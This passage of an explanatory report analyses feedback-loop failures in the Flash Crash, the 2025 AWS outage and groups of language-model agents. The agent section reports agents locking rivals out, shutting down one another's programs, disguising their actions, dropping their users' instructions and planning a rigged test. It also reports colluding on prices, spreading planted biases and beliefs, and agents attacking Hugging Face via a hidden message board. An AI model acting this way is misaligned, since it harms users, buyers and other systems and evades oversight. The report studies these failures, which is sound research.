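In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) called for more automatic pauses and for limits on how far a price may move. The stock exchanges later adopted "limit up, limit down" rules, which keep trades in a share within a band around its recent price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. These rules act on the price loop whatever started it. They would also have prevented Accenture shares from being sold for a cent.

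Other changes addressed particular explanations of the crash. The US banned spoofing. The time allowed for reporting trades made outside the exchanges fell from 90 seconds to 30 in November 2010 and to 10 in 2013. In its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), the CFTC asked firms which safeguards they used, how well these worked and whether more were needed.

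Sudden crashes have continued since 2010. In April 2013 share prices dropped briefly after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US government bonds had a similar episode on 15 October 2014, as did the pound on 7 October 2016. On 24 August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, even though the new limits were in force. Such breakdowns also happened before 2010. The economists Gao and Mizrach found them in US shares in every year from 1993 to 2011, though they became less common over that period, except during the financial crisis.

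IHS Markit thought the price limits gave substantial protection against a repeat of 2010, but that futures, options and shares still needed better coordination. The Chicago and New York markets diverged after the five-second halt, which supports the case for coordination. A pause in one market can stop a cascade there but also remove the price that arbitrageurs in another market rely on.

### Traders that use the same AI

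Officials now worry that AI will make trading programs more alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar models or data could build up similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. In March 2025 IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main risks in its report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*.

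As with the identical cooling units, the reactions add up. If ten firms that rent the same model each respond to a 1% fall by selling 1,000 contracts, other traders have to buy 10,000. If five of the firms used a model that bought 1,000 contracts instead, the orders would cancel out.

However, the Flash Crash suggests that variety is not enough. Waddell & Reed's program, the high-frequency traders and the arbitrageurs had different aims and followed different rules. The loop that the regulators described depended on one of these differences. The sell program relied on heavy trading by others, and the high-frequency traders traded heavily because they did not want to keep what they bought. Requiring firms to use different models would reduce the risk of simultaneous selling but would not prevent a loop of this kind.

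The Bank of England's committee also raised the possibility that a trading model that learns from its profits might learn to make market stress more likely because it earns more during stress, even if no one intended it. The sell program of 2010 did not raise this possibility.

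## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers, storage and databases to other organisations, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began in its data centres in northern Virginia. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites went down. Amazon owned all the main programs involved and published an account of how they affected one another, whereas researchers who study the Flash Crash do not have the trading firms' code.

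The programs were automated controllers that followed fixed rules, such as removing a server that fails a health check, and none of them was learning. This report includes the outage because Amazon's account describes the feedback loops with inside knowledge of the systems, though Amazon was also the company at fault.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) dates the event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, or 14 hours and 32 minutes. The failure had three stages, and each ended only when engineers intervened.

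| Stage | Period | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database's address record empty | 11:48 p.m.–2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Engineers restored the record by hand |
| Server manager swamped by its backlog | 2:25–5:28 a.m. | 3 h 3 min | Engineers limited new work and restarted machines |
| Health checks removing working capacity | 5:30–9:36 a.m. | 4 h 6 min | Engineers switched off the automatic response |

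Clearing other backlogs and lifting temporary limits took most of the remaining time. Some customers' data warehouses did not work again until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October.

### An address record with no addresses

Many AWS services store their data in DynamoDB, the company's database service. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a machine. DynamoDB has hundreds of entry points in a region, so AWS automated their address updates. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which entry points should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. The copies work independently so that two can continue if one fails.

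Only one Enactor at a time can change a given record, and the others have to wait and try again. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described what went wrong in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. One Enactor failed to get its turn several times in a row and fell far behind. With the made-up plan numbers from Howard's slides, the sequence was roughly this:

1. The slow Enactor checked that plan 110 was newer than the plan in use and began to apply it.
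2. While it was waiting for its turn, another Enactor applied plan 145 and started to delete plans that were much older.
3. The slow Enactor replaced plan 145 with plan 110, relying on a check that was now out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted plan 110, and with it every address in DynamoDB's main record.

The next plan should soon have repaired the record. But every update also saved a reference to the plan it replaced, so that engineers could restore it. This time the replaced plan no longer existed, and because the code could not handle its absence, all later updates failed. Howard thought that without this second fault the event would still have been very large, but AWS would have recovered very quickly.

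This first stage therefore lasted because a fault remained unrepaired, not because an overload sustained itself. The repair was slow partly because a separate network fault had, by coincidence, begun in the same minute, and AWS's diagnostic software flagged it as the likely cause, according to Gavin McCullagh, one of the engineers who responded, interviewed in *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025). The engineers concentrated on the network until 12:26 a.m., when they realised that DynamoDB had a bigger problem. They had never had to rewrite the address records by hand, because the automation had always done it, and Howard added that many of their repair tools relied on the Enactor.

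Engineers later had Amazon's AI assistant search the logs. It picked out a failure at 11:49:33, more than a minute after the outage began. The failure was an effect of the deletion, not its cause, but it helped the engineers narrow down the sequence of events.

### A backlog that could not clear

When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., a second system collapsed. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical machine, a temporary record that the machine is under its management. Every few minutes the program has to check the machine's state, which requires DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, these checks failed and the leases slowly expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

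The manager now tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

AWS published no figures for this queue, but a made-up example shows how the manager could get stuck. Suppose the manager can process 100 attempts a minute and each attempt expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 machines join the queue at once, the first 1,000 get their leases. The other 4,000 attempts expire, and those machines rejoin at the back. If the manager still processes the expired attempts, that takes 40 minutes. By then the new attempts have expired too, so the manager stays busy without granting any more leases.

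AWS describes the manager's condition as "congestive collapse" and says it had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the manager's computers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The empty record triggered this collapse, but the collapse continued for three hours after the record was back. Bronson and colleagues named this kind of event a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from Facebook. They define it as an overload in which a system does hardly any useful work, and which continues after its trigger is gone because a *sustaining loop*, such as retries or recovery work, keeps the load high.

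Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and its users send 80. If an answer takes longer than a second, the user's software sends the request again, up to two more times. Normally the queue is short and answers arrive promptly. Then demand jumps to 200 requests a second for ten seconds. Even without retries, this leaves 1,000 requests in the queue, which is ten seconds' work.

Demand now returns to 80 requests a second. If the users' software didn't resend requests, the server would clear the queue in 50 seconds. But every wait is longer than a second, so the software sends each request three times. The server receives 240 requests a second and answers 100, so the queue grows by 140 a second. By the time the server answers a request, the software that sent it has stopped waiting.

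The same server can therefore be either healthy or stuck when users make 80 requests a second. If every attempt times out, each request is sent three times, so the queue shrinks only if users make fewer than about 33 requests a second, which keeps the total below 100. Bronson and colleagues call a system *stable* when its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload by itself, which here means below 33. Between 33 and 100 it is *vulnerable*, meaning that it works well until an overload lasts long enough to leave it stuck.

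Companies run vulnerable systems on purpose because they are cheaper. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, deals with 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database.

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. Requests surged to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds later. When they limited arrivals to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly. The simple rule above would have required fewer than 2.5 a second, since each request can be sent four times. That rule is pessimistic because it assumes that no attempt gets an answer in time,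 and some presumably did.

A system overloaded by retries can sometimes recover without help. *RetryGuard* (2025) reports a test on two real AWS services, in which a program wrote to DynamoDB for every request it received. The service running the program added capacity almost instantly, but DynamoDB adjusted more slowly and refused some of the writes, which the program then retried. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise, and its cost rose by about 20% because it added more capacity than it needed. It recovered because it could add capacity, which the lease manager could not do.

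In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) went through hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. About 45% of the triggers were unnoticed bugs or engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration. Around 35% of incidents involved a surge in load, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Other sustaining loops included resource-intensive error handling and programs competing for the same locks. Outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days.

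Engineers shed load in more than 55% of these cases, by refusing or slowing requests. The researchers used load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure when they chose the cases, so this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. They also had to use judgement where a report gave few details. The survey does not show what share of all outages are metastable.

Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

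Aleksey Charapko, a co-author of the survey, compared a metastable system to a cereal box that is easy to knock over but takes much more effort to stand up again. In Payette (2025), *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, he said he would not be surprised if metastable failure had caused at least part of the AWS outage. The lease manager's collapse fits the definition closely. Charapko also asked users not to keep checking whether their apps were working, since reloading a page adds to the load just as software retries do.

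### Health checks that removed working servers

New virtual servers began launching again at 5:28 a.m., but many could not communicate because another program, the Network Manager, had a large backlog of network settings to send them after the earlier collapse. Meanwhile, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, were bringing new servers into use before all their settings had arrived.

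Health checks on these servers sometimes failed even though the servers and the load balancers were working. The health-check system then removed this equipment from the address records, restored it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered a stronger automatic response, called failover, which withdrew a load balancer's capacity from a whole zone of data centres. If the capacity in the other zones could not carry the traffic, customers got connection errors.

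AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and its engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36. This restored all the healthy capacity and, according to AWS, resolved the connection errors. Network settings continued to arrive late until 10:36, so the delay alone cannot explain the errors, and the automatic response must have caused much of the damage. The engineers stopped only one reaction, unlike the trading halt in the Flash Crash, so the effect of their action is easier to interpret.

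The damage also spread because AWS's software could remove servers faster than it could replace them. From 7:04 a.m., the failed checks caused it to shut down servers used by Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' code on demand. New servers were still hard to start, so Lambda ran short of capacity, and engineers had to hold back its less urgent work.

It is unclear whether this stage was metastable, because the account does not say whether the loss of capacity made more checks fail. If it did not, the switching might have stopped once the network settings caught up. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* describes a similar incident at a large gaming company in which the feedback loop was complete. A manager program was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another.

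After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and missed their signals, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep at once but took much longer to wake. By the time new ones woke, so few others were active that the new ones were overloaded too. The number of active servers kept swinging even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The paper proposes delaying each sleep command by more than the waking time plus the time the manager waits for a signal, so that replacements are in place before the manager removes anything. The researchers proved that this works in a simplified model, in which overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, but they did not report using it in the company's data centres.

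### Fix the bug or fix the loops?

The fault in the Enactors explains all of the harm in the sense that there would have been no outage that night without it. But it explains little of how long the disruption lasted, because the address record was empty for only 18% of the 14½ hours, and the rest of the disruption came after engineers had restored it.

Neither answer measures the harm. While the record was empty, no program could make a new connection to DynamoDB in the region through its usual address. Later, the database worked and existing virtual servers kept running. The failures then mainly affected new servers, some load balancers and the services that relied on them. An hour of the first stage may therefore have harmed customers more than an hour of the third, but AWS did not publish figures that would settle this.

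The hours are also hard to divide because the second stage depended on how long the first lasted. Leases expired gradually, so a quicker repair would have left fewer to rebuild. In the made-up example, the manager can replace 1,000 leases before any attempt expires, but with 5,000 it gets stuck. A somewhat shorter database failure might not have caused a collapse.

The case for fixing the bug is that the task was definite and AWS could check that it was done. The company switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide within hours. Engineers had corrected and checked the code by 22 October with the help of a mathematical model of the system, and the new version was running in every region by 28 October. Improving the lease manager or the health checks would not have restored the database any sooner.

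But this repair protects only against this trigger. Any other fault that cut off the database for as long could also have let the leases expire. DynamoDB had already failed in the same region on 20 September 2015, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes. Huang and colleagues attribute that failure to a surge in load and a network disruption, and they include retries among the loops that sustained it. Similarly, Howard said he learns little from the worst of AWS's internal failure reports, which describe finding a bug, fixing it and adding a test, because each bug is different.

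The loops are therefore the better target for shortening the next outage. In slides on the survey, Huang (2022) recommended both breaking the loop to recover and fixing the trigger to prevent a repeat. AWS's plans cover both. Besides correcting the Enactors, it promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover, to slow the work entering its network-settings system when the queue is long, and to test the lease manager's recovery. The changes to the load balancer and the network-settings system limit a loop whatever starts it.

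Besides shedding load, a server can break a loop by changing the order in which it handles requests. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* models a server that can handle 35 requests per step and receives 30, with clients that retry every four steps until they get an answer. After a long enough surge, old retries fill the queue and the server never catches up. If it answers first attempts before retries, it can recover without rejecting any requests.

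Finding the loops in advance is harder. The same paper proves that, under its assumptions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components in which each can disrupt the next while acting to stabilise itself. Engineers could search for such cycles, but only among the influences they know about. In one incident the paper cites, the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. One program put the server to sleep, a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, and the extra work kept it hot. Temperature was part of the loop, but software designers rarely include it in their models.

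A single company owned the programs, but that did not help enough. Separate teams at AWS build and run their own services, so the objection that somebody always has a view of the whole is weaker at this scale. Amazon also knew of the danger. Five months before the outage, it published *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), which showed how engineers could combine mathematical models, simulations and tests to predict when a service is vulnerable. Alvaro and colleagues later reported that models of three or fewer servers and queues were enough to reproduce many such problems, though an engineer still has to choose which servers and queues to model.

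Fixing a loop can also create a new one. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) points out that health checks are meant to make services more reliable, and that the new limit on removing capacity adds more automation. The limit could, for instance, keep traffic flowing to servers that really have failed. The post does not oppose the change, but it argues that companies should also prepare for unforeseen failures by giving engineers manual controls and experience using them. The third stage of the outage supports the point about experience, because the control that ended it already existed, yet engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes from detecting the problem to switching off failover.

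## Groups of language-model agents

The programs in Amazon's outage resent requests according to rules that engineers had written. A language-model agent can write such a program itself and change it when it doesn't work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what groups of the company's Claude models did when they shared a job queue, a codebase or a market. The models did not train between steps and adapted only to what they read, such as a rejection from the queue or a change to a file.

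### Asking more often because others do

In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

A made-up example shows how scarcity can cause this. Suppose 20 agents each send one request a second to a queue that accepts two jobs a second, chosen at random from the requests. Each agent gets a job accepted about every ten seconds. If one agent starts sending ten requests a second, it makes 10 of every 29 requests, and its share of accepted jobs rises from 5% to 34%. The other 19 now wait an average of 14.5 seconds, and each could shorten its wait by sending requests faster too. Once all 20 send ten requests a second, the average wait returns to ten seconds, but the system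 must handle ten times as many requests as at the start. If refusing requests also uses up capacity, the queue accepts fewer jobs than before, and the longer waits lead the agents to send requests even more often.

In the earlier retry example, the users' software sent each request at most three times, which limited the extra load. An agent that sets its own rate has no such limit. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "competitive resource overreach" for this type of failure, in which each agent's demand is rational but the total exceeds capacity, even though a workable way of sharing that capacity exists.

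The run shows how far such a loop can go, but not how much work was lost to it, because Anthropic does not report the system's capacity. The 117 jobs may have been nearly all that the system could accept. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules as a possible remedy, but says this depends on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, measured overload in a simpler setting. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%, though other conditions also differed between the two sets of runs. Agents that requested at random, with odds matched to the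 capacity, would have overloaded the resource in about 26% to 31% of rounds.

That is a demanding standard, because the random agents' odds of requesting suit the goal of preventing overload, whereas the language models had to maximise their own scores. They gained a point for requesting when there was room or holding back during an overload, and lost a point otherwise. With three agents and one unit, the equilibrium under this scoring is for each agent to request half the time, which overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. Some of the overload may therefore come from the scoring rather than poor judgement by the models.

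### Copies that decide alike

Any user would be tempted to ask more often for a scarce resource. Near-identical agents make the problem worse because they tend to react in the same way at the same time. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a computer game together, 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name. In another experiment, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does well by cooperating but each player can gain by betraying the others. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, so their scores fell.

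Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake. If they decide independently, three of them make it on average, and all 30 practically never do. If they always decide alike, nobody makes it nine times out of ten, and all 30 make it the tenth time. The average is the same in both cases, so a test of one agent cannot reveal the difference. In general, if each of n agents does something with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number that do it is

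np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 30 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 between their demands makes the variance of total demand 3.9 times as large as it would be if the demands were uncorrelated. A shared resource fails when demand peaks, so its operator has to consider this variance as well as the average.

The clearest evidence that similarity among agents causes instability comes from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). The researchers gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. When the agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could read how many requests each server had received and refused, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A refused all moved to B, and the eight that B refused all went back to A. All 12 groups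 followed this exact sequence. When the researchers hid the counts, the agents finished their jobs sooner.

In a later test, nine agents with one round left read a record showing that server A, which had been out of service, was working again. A good split between A and B would complete eight jobs, but if all nine agents chose A, only six would get done. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B, the smaller server, and completed even fewer jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

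Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average when their nine numbers differed, but 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. Both versions used the same set of prompts, and the agents chose A about equally often in both (158 and 160 times out of 216), so the difference came from which agents shared a group. In Ethernet, random waiting times keep two machines from colliding again, and the private numbers had a similar effect. The numbers also helped Gemini, but Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time regardless of them, and GPT-6 Luna nearly always did.

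The same team compared agents with people in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads every day. An even split gives a journey of 60 minutes. Without any traffic report, nearly every agent changed roads each morning, and the average journey took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the less crowded road cut this to 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road day after day, and the average rose to 95 minutes. A typical agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

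Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes per journey. Some of them consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. Giving agents different information can help in a similar way. In groups of 20 agents, journeys took 71 minutes when everyone received the previous day's travel times, 95 when everyone received the tip and warning, and 65 when five received the warning and the rest received the travel times.

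This result also depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

Copies of a model sometimes divide up work and sometimes duplicate it. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws and a forum for discussion, they specialised in different kinds of flaw. But when agents had to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could communicate. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less alike because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Its examples therefore show what can happen when copies work on invented tasks, but not how often agents from different companies will act alike.

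### Three copies with incompatible orders

Similar agents can also come into conflict when their instructions differ. In an experiment inspired by behaviour it had observed in real use, Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. The copies did not know about each other at first, and every step one took towards its goal undid some of another's work. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

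All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They protected their own work, then shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. One agent's defensive action looked like an attack to the next, which responded more forcefully. Their reactions to one another escalated, like those of the two booksellers on Amazon.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

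- force, when one agent locked the others out
- withdrawal, when all but one gave up
- truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop
- no settlement within the four hours.

With Mythos 5, one of the newer models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

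Greater ability alone did not make agents more restrained. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so an episode counted as a truce may include a period when some agents were locked out. A more capable agent can also lock others out sooner.

A truce may not give the users what they want either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents ended their conflict by holding a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, although no human had chosen the winning language. One agent planned to propose a test that looked neutral but would probably favour its own language.

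Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, sees a trade-off in training language-model agents. An agent should be firm enough to resist bad influence from others, but not so eager to finish its own task that it takes extreme measures.

Agents can also avoid conflict by working separately. In the game-building experiments, agents running on the oldest models changed the same files, and most of their proposed changes never became part of the shared program. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by rarely editing one another's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared a substantial amount of code and still got most of their changes accepted.

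### Steady prices at the buyers' expense

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, similarity among the agents led to stability. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

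A monitor that looked for oscillations would not flag such a market, even though its buyers would pay more than under competition. However, identical prices alone do not prove collusion, because fully competitive sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price. Anthropic does not report how far prices stayed above the wholesale cost.

### Errors that pass between agents

Copies of a model can make the same mistake without contact, but agents can also pass mistakes to each other. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six widely used frameworks for running groups of agents, in which a single planted error could lead to widespread failure. A program that governed the messages between agents suppressed the spread of errors without changing how the group was organised.

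An engineer can estimate the danger in advance by measuring how each agent responds to a faulty message and combining the measurements, much as the loop gain combines the effects of each part of a loop. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to six ways of organising agents. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect ordering, compared with 0.47 for a method that did not model the individual agents' responses.

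The best-known figures on this subject come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with groups in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. It reports that groups of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. It cannot measure contagion between the independent agents, because they did not communicate with one another.

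The amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks. If a single agent fails 50 tasks out of 100, a group would fail 55 to 65. This is an average, and results differed widely between tasks. Centrally coordinated groups did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, while independent agents did 70% worse at a planning task.

An error can also persist after its source is removed. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had panels of four agents score job applicants over five rounds. For two rounds, they instructed one agent to favour candidates according to ethnic or gender stereotypes. The bias spread to the rest of the panel and remained after the researchers removed the instructions. In the terms used for the AWS outage, the instructions were the trigger, and the agents kept the failure going by reading one another's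 assessments.

In the same study, code review by agents reduced security flaws by up to half overall, but some types of flaw became more common from round to round in the code the reviewers approved. A falling total can therefore hide a growing weakness that all the agents share.

Agents may also converge without influencing one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of agents with the same agents working alone. The groups ended up with less diverse opinions in 98 of 108 comparisons, but the solitary agents also lost 44% of their variance on average. Without such a comparison, a researcher may attribute agreement to conversation when the model would have produced it anyway.

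Conversation can also fail to correct a shared mistake. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined with the others', pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

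### Ideas that spread themselves

An idea spreads further if it includes an instruction to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested such ideas in a team of six coding agents, one of which began with instructions to spread a belief. The beliefs included harmless ones, such as a love of whales, and harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over people. In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in their files.

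An idea spreads only if each agent that holds it passes it to more than one new agent on average; otherwise it dies out. This average is a kind of loop gain. If an agent meets m new agents and passes the idea on in a fraction p of those meetings, the gain is mp. In the second experiment, p was 55% when agents had saved the idea in the file that formed part of their standing instructions, and 17% when they had saved it elsewhere. For the idea to spread, an agent would therefore have to meet about two new agents in the first case and about six in the second.

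Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions was enough to make it almost completely immune to them, and agents with the warning often persuaded agents that carried an idea to drop it. Agents with work to do also passed ideas on less often, mostly because they got distracted. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and the more capable models tended to resist them better, with exceptions. On a simulated social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get an idea to spread by persuasion alone. They also found no evidence that ideas spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

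Anderson cautions that these results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real group. Anderson also describes a real case in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were. But agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another's misconduct.

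### Mixing models

If copies of a model fail together, using different models may help, but how much depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose three models each answer 10% of questions wrongly and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time if the errors are independent, but 10% of the time, the same as a single model, if the models always err together.

Real models fall in between. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites two studies. Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three versions of a program written by agents reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models made failures less correlated, but that reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently.

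Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even if their designs and makers differ. This makes it harder to assemble a group that is both accurate and diverse. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's real diversity. When Ganesh and colleagues mixed models, the groups still amplified particular security flaws and spread the planted bias.

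Combining different models seems to help more when the aim is variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that groups of different models produced a wider range of ideas than groups of a single model. This doesn't conflict with the results on errors, because models can have different ideas and still miss the same flaw.

Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that diversity can do harm when agents share a resource. Seven agents with very small models from three families repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, diverse groups overloaded it more often than a simple baseline did. When there was more room, diverse groups that also learned from their results almost never overloaded it.

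Johnson's baseline, however, was a calculation of how often seven coin-flippers, rather than seven identical language models, would overload the resource if their odds matched its capacity. The language models did not know that capacity. When the resource was scarce, among the groups that learned, the calculated results for identical agents were worse than the measured results for diverse ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for matching the agents' behaviour to the available capacity than for giving them all the same model.

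## Finding the cause after a failure

After a failure, engineers tend to look for the cause so they know what to repair, and courts may look for it to decide who should pay. If several programs produced the failure by reacting to one another, the cause can be hard to identify even with complete records, because the usual tests for causation work badly on feedback loops.

### Would it have happened anyway?

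The but-for test asks whether the failure would have happened without a particular action or component. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in civil injury cases.

In the office with two cooling units, each unit corrects for 120% of the error it measures (k = 1.2). Together they multiply the error by −1.4 at every step, so it grows, whereas one unit alone would multiply it by −0.2 and shrink it. Because removing either unit stops the growth, the removal test identifies both as causes.

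With three units, the multiplier is 1 − 3.6 = −2.6. If any one were removed, it would be −1.4, and the error would still grow. By this test, none of the three is a cause, although nothing else in the room could be causing the swings. Philosophers call such cases *overdetermined*.

Whether a unit counts as a cause also depends on how the investigator describes the failure. Suppose the room starts 1 degree too warm and an alarm sounds when it is 20 degrees off target. The alarm sounds at step 4 with three units and at step 9 with two. Removing any one of the three units would delay the alarm but not prevent it, so each is a but-for cause of the alarm sounding within five steps but not of it sounding at all.

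In a chaotic system, the test instead finds too many causes. In the model of two roads, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point on the first day led to quite different traffic by day 18. Almost any small event on the first day would therefore count as a cause of the jam on day 18. An investigator would learn more by asking why such jams are common. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this a question of type causality, as opposed to the actual causality of a single event.

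### Parts of a cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causality for cases where the but-for test gives the wrong answer. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so under the but-for test Suzy's throw is not a cause.

Halpern's 2015 version lets the investigator remove the suspected cause while holding other facts as they actually were. One such fact is that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, the front driver's braking in a line of unstable cars caused the jam that formed, even if another driver would soon have started one.

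Holding facts fixed does not make any one of the three cooling units a cause, because the other two were running. But the definition also allows a group of events to be a cause if the group contains nothing unnecessary. The room settles when any two units are removed, so each pair is a cause and each unit is *part of a cause*. The two earlier versions of the definition let the investigator imagine that another unit was absent, so each unit counts as a cause by itself.

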